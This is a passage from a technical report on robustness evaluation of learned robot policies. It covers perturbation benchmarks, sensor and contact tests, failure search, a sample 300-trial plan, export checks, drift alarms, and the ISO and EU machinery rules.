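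*Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes plans for RoboColosseum, a larger project in preparation with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plans call for more than 100 robots, 140 environments and 10,000 hours of testing, with every rollout published, including the failures. Spread evenly, that is about 71 hours per environment. At one rollout a minute, 14 policies could each be tested 300 times in each environment, enough to detect failure rates of about 1%. Published failures would also let outsiders apply their own success criteria, for example by counting dropped or scratched objects.

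### Errors that more trials do not reduce

Confidence intervals describe chance variation, not errors from a test that measures the wrong thing. For example, in the first version of a push test on Bora's simulated humanoid, a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50%.

The test had started all the robots together, waited a fixed time and then pushed them, so every robot was at the same point in its stride. A walking robot is much easier to knock over at some points than at others, and the test measured the risk of a fall at that one point instead of the average risk over the whole stride. Adding robots would have made the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to that average. Bora corrected the test by pushing each robot at a random moment within a one-second window, which is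 longer than one step cycle. The fall rates for walking robots then rose with the size of the push, from 3% at 0.5 metres per second to 47% at 2.0. An apparent difference between pushes from the left and from the right also disappeared.

Bora found another error in how the test summarised its results. The program reported the largest push that caused no falls from at least one direction, but it was meant to report the largest push the robot survived from every direction. The summary therefore showed no falls, even though pushes from another direction knocked over 38% of the robots. The program should have found the limit for each direction and reported the lowest.

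Tests on real robots have similar problems. *AutoEval* ran the same policy through nine rounds of 50 trials over about 11 hours. The scores were stable for seven rounds, then fell after about eight hours, which the paper attributes to overheated motors. If an experimenter tests one policy in the morning and another in the evening, the second may look worse only because the robot is hot. *AutoEval* now pauses the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. Alternating the policies would spread the effect evenly between them.

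*AutoEval* also repeats any trial in which a motor fails and excludes the failed attempt from the results. These failures often happen because the arm hits something hard. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing how well policies have learned the task, but in a factory every one would count as a failure. The success criterion therefore omits rough handling, as a reward can.

Experimenters can also introduce bias, for instance by scoring a borderline result more generously for their own policy. Abuelsamen recommends a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which experimenters write down the success criterion in advance, alternate the policies without knowing which is running, and have someone else score the results.

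### Agreement that may not survive drift or new friction

Paired studies mostly compare simulation and reality under normal conditions, with a calibrated robot and unworn surfaces. The SIMPLER study also changed the real scene, but only in ways that affect the images. Patterned tabletops lowered real success by 25% on average and simulated success by 24%. The study varied friction and mass only in the simulator. The correlation with real scores stayed high, so the ranking can be reliable even when those values are somewhat wrong. This doesn't show that the simulator would predict the effect of a real gripper pad wearing smooth.

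Rankings can also change with conditions. Abuelsamen describes a simulated benchmark, Bench2Dex, in which the best policy under normal conditions succeeded in about half its rollouts. When several conditions changed at once, its success rate fell to about a fifth and another policy did best. Safety margins measured in simulation can be wrong too. Laikago's pacing gait transferred well, but the real robot could carry less than half as much with it as the simulated one.

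The earlier grip example shows how a simulator can match reality at one friction value but not at another. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip holds both on the real robot and in a simulator with a four-sided friction pyramid, so a paired study would find perfect agreement. At 0.4, the real object falls, but the simulated one can stay in place. Even thousands of trials at 0.5 would not reveal this difference.

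## What a robustness evaluation should test

Finding out whether a grip still holds at a friction coefficient of 0.4 requires lowering the friction to that value and testing the grip. A *perturbation test* like this one changes one condition by a known amount and measures the change in performance. Researchers have built several simulated benchmarks from such tests, mostly with changes that a camera can see.

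### What perturbation benchmarks have found

*The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an early example, varies 14 factors, including colours, lighting, camera position, distracting objects and some physical properties, across 20 tasks. Changing one factor cut the success rates of the five policies tested by 30–50%, and changing several at once cut them by at least 75%.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, made seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. These are the success rates of four of their ten models under some of the changes:

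| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% | 91.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| $\pi_0$-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT_m had the best unchanged score of all ten. With the camera moved, $\pi_0$-fast did best, and with a new starting pose UniVLA did.

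Newer policies lose less performance when test conditions change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO rollouts and, without further training, in 80.03% of 10,030 *LIBERO-Plus* variants. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports that its method was still weakest when the camera position or starting pose changed, with success rates of 69.7% and 66.0%, compared with 98.3% under new lighting.

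A small drop in success can also be a bad sign. In tests by Fei and colleagues, rewording the instruction hardly affected some models because they were ignoring the wording. When the researchers left the instruction blank, one model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, because the models still tended to go for the original object.

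Bench2Dex (2026) has 26 two-handed tasks and two kinds of perturbation, one that leaves the correct action unchanged and one that alters it. Ruan, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-Dex*, give the current scores, each from 1,300 simulated rollouts:

| Entry | Normal | Same action correct | Different action correct | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Dex 1.5 | 65.3% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
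| PyRUA-Dex | 60.8% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 with touch | 44.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 29.2% |
| MXI | 38.4% | 35.8% | 37.3% | 36.0% |

ME-Dex leads under normal conditions, and PyRUA-Dex leads under combined changes. PyRUA-Dex is a set of programs that AI coding agents wrote and that measure the scene again in every rollout. It is the researchers' own entry, but the order of GR00T and MXI, which other teams built, also reverses under combined changes.

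Fei and colleagues define a measure of whether two changes do extra harm together. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their definition simplifies to saying that the combination does extra harm if

$$s_{11} < \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}$$

If a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally, 80% with a moved camera and 70% with a new starting pose, it should succeed about 59% of the time with both changes (0.80 × 0.70 / 0.95), assuming each reduces success by the same proportion with or without the other. A measured rate of 45% would mean that the changes do more harm together than their separate effects predict.

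By this measure, combined changes on Bench2Dex did less harm than expected. The formula gives 49% for ME-Dex, but the measured rate was 56.1%. Perhaps the same fragile tasks fail under either change, so adding the second causes few new failures. The sets of scenes probably also differ in difficulty, since GR00T did twice as well with both changes as with one of them alone. Combined scores therefore have to be measured directly, and a fair test would use the same scenes under every condition.

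### What these benchmarks leave out

The listed factors include neither sensors that drift over hours nor parts that wear. In *LIBERO-Plus*, "sensor noise" means distorted camera images, such as blurred ones. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) comes closer, with settings in which the simulator introduces a fault at the start of a rollout and keeps it until the end. Such a fault is an offset in this report's terms.

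The scores don't measure harm either. The Bench2Dex score combines success, the share of stages completed and speed, so a robot that dents every box can still get a perfect score. *RoboPRO* (2026), which applies perturbations in cluttered scenes, notes that work on manipulation safety also reports collision rates.

An evaluation that covers all three causes of failure therefore has to combine published tests with new ones:

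| Cause | What to change or measure | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | camera position, starting pose | published: Fei and colleagues |
| | a fault present for the whole run | published: *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
| | sudden offsets, slow ramps, frozen images, delay | inferred from experiments on sensor error |
| Contact | resistance that a camera can't see | published: Xiang and colleagues |
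| | friction, stiffness and payload beyond the training range; worn parts | inferred from experiments on contact |
| Reward | constraint violations, human effort | published: Gao and colleagues |
| | peak force, damage, near misses | inferred from audits of rewards |
| All three | combined changes | published: Fei and colleagues |
| | recovery and stopping in mid-task | inferred, partly from the dancing humanoid |

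### Sensor tests

An experimenter can imitate most sensor faults in software while the real robot runs:

- **Step:** the reported position of the object jumps by 10 millimetres during a run and stays wrong.
- **Ramp:** the error grows by 1 millimetre with each trial.
- **Dropout:** the camera image freezes for half a second as the hand approaches. A frozen image looks valid, so it is a harder test than a missing one.
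- **Delay:** readings arrive 50 milliseconds late while the arm is moving.

An evaluation should pair each false shift in the sensor reading with a trial in which the object really moves by the same amount, as in Malili's experiment. A policy that ignores both shifts has stopped using the sensor, much as the models in *LIBERO-Plus* had stopped using the instruction.

A short test can also miss failures caused by drift. If an error grows by $d$ per hour and the policy tolerates an error of $e$, failures begin after $e/d$ hours. With drift of 1 millimetre an hour and a tolerance of 10 millimetres, failures begin after ten hours, so 300 one-minute trials, which take five hours, would miss them. The software ramp compresses those ten hours of drift into ten trials to test how the policy responds, but measuring how fast the real sensors drift requires a long run on the robot.

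Short runs also miss ordinary failures. The final version of Shehata's dancing humanoid completed 99.7% of its ten-second simulated training episodes. A 9.7-minute performance contains 58 ten-second stretches. If the risk of failure is the same and independent in each, the chance of completing all of them is 84%. The first version completed 98.3% of its simulated episodes but fell in every recorded hardware trial.

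### Contact tests

Tests at the edge of the training range check whether training worked, and tests beyond it show where the policy starts to fail. If training covered friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8, sensible test values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Experimenters can check a pad's friction by tilting the pad until a test object slides, which happens at about 22° for a coefficient of 0.4 and 17° for 0.3. They should measure before and after each set of trials, because the trials polish the pad.

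Xiang and colleagues' printed door handles and power outlets are a good model for robustness tests, because swapping the spring changes the force needed without changing the appearance. The researchers also vary how far a part has to turn, such as 45° or 60° for a doorknob. In their tests, policies that used only cameras had trouble detecting and reacting to contact, and adding touch sensors did not meaningfully improve the results.

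Pads taken from working robots are the most realistic parts for testing wear. Sanding a new pad may reproduce the friction of an old one, but not its tears or its insensitive touch sensors.

The experimenter also has to work out whether the task is still possible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* requires this of its obstacles, which must leave the arm a route free of collisions. For a grip, the formula $N = mg/(2\mu)$ settles the matter. Suppose an object breaks at 20 newtons and the controller limits each finger to 18:

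| Condition | Force needed per finger | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg, friction 0.3 | 16.4 N | lift |
| 1.25 kg, friction 0.4 | 15.3 N | lift |
| 1.25 kg, friction 0.3 | 20.4 N | leave it and ask for help |

The robot can cope with either change alone but not with both together. A test that counted only lifts would score the right decision in the last row as a failure.

### Measuring harm, near misses and human help

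A grasping evaluation should set its success criterion carefully, because a short test can miss slow slipping. Abuelsamen found one paper that required a robot hand to hold an object for 20 seconds and another that required half a second in simulation. An object slipping through the fingers at 5 millimetres per second would move 2.5 millimetres in the short test and 10 centimetres in the long one.

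An evaluation should measure harm with instruments that neither the policy nor its reward uses. A force sensor inside the test object records how hard the fingers squeeze even when the fingertip sensors have worn out. Evaluators should also inspect the objects afterwards. Energy use and motor temperature can reveal a joint that pushes against its limit, like the waist of Bora's simulated humanoid.

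Recording near misses can expose a risk that a count of broken objects misses. Suppose the peak force in 100 lifts averages 17 newtons, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the object breaks at 20. If the forces follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of lifts will break the object, but there is a 10% chance that none of the 100 does. Even then, the risk would still be visible in the recorded forces. The 2.3% estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which often fits worst at the extremes.

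An evaluation should count every human rescue as a failure of the robot to work on its own, and record how long the rescue took. Gao and colleagues measure dependence on people separately from safety, because a robot can reduce the number of human interventions by not asking for help when it needs it.

### Recovery and safe stopping

A recovery test disturbs the robot in the middle of a task, for instance by pulling the object partly out of its grip, and records whether it finishes without help. The evaluation should also record the stage at which each run fails. If a robot completes each of a task's five stages 80% of the time, it completes the whole task only 33% of the time, and that overall rate doesn't show where the failures occurred.

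Ruan and colleagues classified 341 failed simulated runs of an early version of their programs. In 68% of them, the program stopped with at least 30% of its allowed steps unused. Later versions retried failed stages, and further work on the weakest stages helped raise success from 44.6% to 60.6%.

The evaluation should test how the robot stops, because the safe way to stop depends on what the robot is doing. Cutting the power may make a gripper drop a glass, so the test should include a power cut while the gripper is holding an object. A balancing robot falls over without power, and holding its pose doesn't always keep it upright. When Shehata's humanoid tried to hold its pose with the ankle settings of its walking controller, it slowly collapsed. Stiffer ankles solved the problem. Handing control between the manufacturer's software and the learned policy also left the motors without torque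 for 45 to 141 milliseconds, and the knees sagged by 3 to 5° in that time.

### Searching for failures

With five factors at four levels each, there are 1,024 combinations, too many to try on a robot. *Adaptive failure search* uses each result to choose the next test. For a single factor it can be as simple as repeated halving. If a grip holds at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and fails at 0.2, the next test is at 0.5, and after six tests the experimenter knows the breaking point to within 0.01. A grid that fine would need about 60 tests. (Halving works only if the grip fails consistently below the breaking point, so each value may need a few repeats.)

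When several factors vary, a statistical model can guide the search for failures. It uses the results so far to estimate the chance of failure for every combination of settings, and how uncertain each estimate is. The search then tests a combination where failure looks likely or the estimate is uncertain, updates the model and repeats. Most of these tests can run in simulation, with the robot reserved for the worst cases.

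*Predictive red teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicts a policy's failures without running it in the new conditions. An image generator edits recorded camera views, for example to change the lighting or add objects. A detector then measures how unusual each edited image is for the policy and converts this into a predicted success rate. In more than 500 real trials under twelve changed conditions, the predictions were off by just under 19 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough for choosing which conditions to test, but not for passing or failing a policy. The method also can't predict the effect of a smooth gripper pad, because it looks much like a rough one.

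The share of failures in such a search is not a failure rate, because the search looks for trouble on purpose. Suppose wet objects make up 1% of a robot's work, but the search spends half of its 100 trials on them. The robot drops 35 of 50 wet objects and none of 50 dry ones. The raw share of failures is 35%, while the rate in use is about $0.01 \times 70\% = 0.7\%$. In general, each trial needs a weight:

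$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{s(x_i)}$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is how often condition $x_i$ occurs in use, and $s(x_i)$ is how often the search chose it. Engineers rarely know $p$ well, and they can't estimate the contribution of a condition the search never tried. Even in this example, 50 dry trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% on dry objects, which would be much larger than the 0.7%.

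### A plan for 300 real trials

The following plan is an illustration based on the evidence above, not a published protocol. It tests a two-fingered robot that moves jars from a crate to a shelf. The jars weigh up to 1.25 kilograms and break at 20 newtons, so the controller limits each finger to 18 newtons. Training covered friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8. The owner wants a failure rate below 5% in ordinary work.

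| Part | Trials | Conditions | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary work | 100 | jars and positions drawn at random from real orders, over three days | at most 1 failure |
| single changes | 80 | 8 conditions, 10 trials each | at most 1 failure per condition |
| combined changes | 40 | 4 conditions, 10 trials each | at most 1 wrong outcome per condition |
| long shift | 40 | 10 trials at the start and after 4, 8 and 12 hours of work | at most 1 failure in each 10, no steady rise in slipping |
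| recovery and stopping | 20 | 10 jars pulled in the grip, 10 stops, some by power cut | no broken jar, no uncontrolled movement |
| failure search | 20 | the worst conditions found in simulation | none; engineers examine every failure |

The eight single changes are a 0.5° error in the shoulder's zero position, an object position error that grows from 1 to 10 millimetres, a frozen camera image, 50 milliseconds of extra delay, a friction coefficient of 0.4, a friction coefficient of 0.3, pads with half the normal stiffness, and worn pads. The jars weigh 1 kilogram in the friction tests.

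The combined changes are:

1. 1.25 kilograms with friction of 0.3, where the robot should leave the jar alone.
2. The wrong shoulder zero with the extra delay. At a reach of 0.7 metres and a speed of 0.2 metres per second, these put the hand off by about 6 and 10 millimetres. A gripper with 12 millimetres of clearance on each side avoids the jar in either case but can hit it when the errors add up.
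3. Worn pads with a camera image that freezes during the lift.
4. Friction of 0.4 with a false object position.

In every trial, a sensor inside the jar records the peak force. A reading above 18 newtons counts as a failure. A broken jar or a collision with a neighbouring jar stops the evaluation until somebody has found the cause. The testers write these rules down beforehand. They also mix the order of the single and combined changes so that a hot motor doesn't distort the results for just one change or combination.

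The plan allows only one failure in 100 ordinary trials because one failure gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.7% on the failure rate, while two give 6.2%. This rule is strict enough that a policy with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 74% chance of passing. A policy that fails 5% of the time has about a 4% chance.

Ten trials per condition can reliably detect only a large increase in failures. If the rule allows at most one failure in ten trials, a robot that fails half the time under a changed condition has a 1% chance of passing, but one that fails 20% of the time has a 38% chance. The rule can also produce false alarms. If the true failure rate is 2% under each of the twelve changed conditions, there is an 18% chance that the robot will break the rule in at least one of them.

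If the robot fails under a test condition, engineers can exclude that condition from its permitted work or change the policy. If they change the policy, they have to repeat the 100 ordinary trials, because those trials tested the old one. They also shouldn't tune the new policy on the test conditions. Ruan and colleagues avoid this by using separate sets of scenes for developing a program, choosing between versions and running the final test.

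Spending all 300 trials on ordinary work could have shown a failure rate below 1%, but would not have tested wear, drift or stopping. The mixed plan can't detect failures that happen once in a thousand jobs, and it covers only a twelve-hour shift, so it misses natural drift over weeks. It uses one robot, and other units of the same model may be calibrated differently. It also doesn't cover wet jars, unfamiliar containers or people reaching into the crate.

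### The settings in the exported file

Before running any trials, an evaluation should check the file that carries the trained policy to the robot, because it can contain more than the network. Shehata's file also held 11 configuration entries, including the stiffness and damping of each joint, the default pose and the length of the dance. The robot's software applied these settings whenever it switched to the dance.

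Corrupted motor settings made the robot tremble and fall. The network itself was correct, but each new export made the robot unstable in a different way. Although the simulator had varied the motor settings by up to 20% in either direction during training, no training score could have revealed the fault, because it arose afterwards.

Shehata changed the export procedure, added an automatic check of the file and wrote a repair tool that restores the settings without retraining. A second check catches files with no configuration at all. The paper doesn't publish the exact rules, but an engineer could build a similar check in four steps:

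1. Before training, store the intended settings in a separate file.
2. Export the policy twice and compare the results. Random values would differ.
3. Compare every setting with the stored one, and refuse to load the policy if any is missing or more than 1% off.
4. Run the exported file in a simulator, using the robot's own control software. Shehata does this too.

The comparison in step 3 is unlikely to produce a match by chance. A stiffness scaled by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 has a 5% chance of landing within 1% of the right value. If the 29 joints vary independently, the chance that all of them land that close is practically zero.

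The training settings also need checking. In the same project, Shehata switched off the persistent position errors to export one version and never switched them back on, so all later versions trained without them.

### Calibration gates, drift alarms and retests

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends making calibration a condition of release. Engineers record each robot's calibration version, move the robot to a known reference pose and compare the joint readings with the expected values. The reference has to be physical, such as a metal stop or a fitted jig, because a robot positioned using a joint sensor with a wrong zero will show the expected reading even when the joint is in the wrong place.

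After release, a *drift alarm* watches for slow change. A standard method is the cumulative sum. Suppose 2% of grasps normally slip and engineers want to know when the rate has risen to 6%. The score $S$ starts at zero, and after each grasp

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + x), \qquad x = \begin{cases} \ln(0.06/0.02) = 1.10 & \text{after a slip}\\ \ln(0.94/0.98) = -0.04 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

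The alarm sounds when the score $S$ reaches 5. At a slip rate of 2%, the score keeps falling back to zero, and false alarms occur about once in 10,000 grasps. At 6%, the alarm sounds after fewer than 200 grasps on average. It won't sound if worn touch sensors no longer detect slips, so a camera should also count slips.

An alarm should lead to an inspection and a retest, and so should any deliberate change:

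| Event | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| new network, training settings or control software | the whole plan |
| new export of the same network | the settings check and a few ordinary trials |
| recalibration, or a new camera or joint sensor | the reference pose and the sensor tests |
| new pads, gripper or type of load | the contact tests |
| drift alarm | inspection, then the tests for the suspected part |

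These rules are inferences, but some cases support them. Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses after an update to a different function. In Ruan and colleagues' work, a piano program completed all 32 simulated test layouts. After the team corrected the simulator to match the real robot, the program completed none. After another round of work, it completed 31.

A robot should be used only under the conditions in which it was tested. Shehata ran no trials with the battery below 30–40%, which protects the robot but means the results don't apply to a robot with a low battery.

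### Standards and law

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and the workplace. Manufacturers and installers have to assess the risks, provide safety functions such as protective stops and speed limits, and verify that these functions work. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a space with people, including limits on contact force for people's safety. The standard doesn't set a success rate for the task or limit damage to the objects the robot handles.

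In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. This category could include a learned system that decides when to stop for a person, but may exclude a fixed grasping policy behind a separate, conventional force limiter. Self-evolving safety systems must record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, and manufacturers must keep versions of safety software traceable for five years after installation.

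The regulation also has something like a retest trigger. A physical or software change to a machine can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or raises a risk. Whoever made the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new safety assessment. Slow wear isn't a modification, so manufacturers have to deal with it through their risk assessment and maintenance instructions.

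These rules don't suit balancing robots well, because the usual emergency stop cuts power and makes them fall. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright on legs or wheels.
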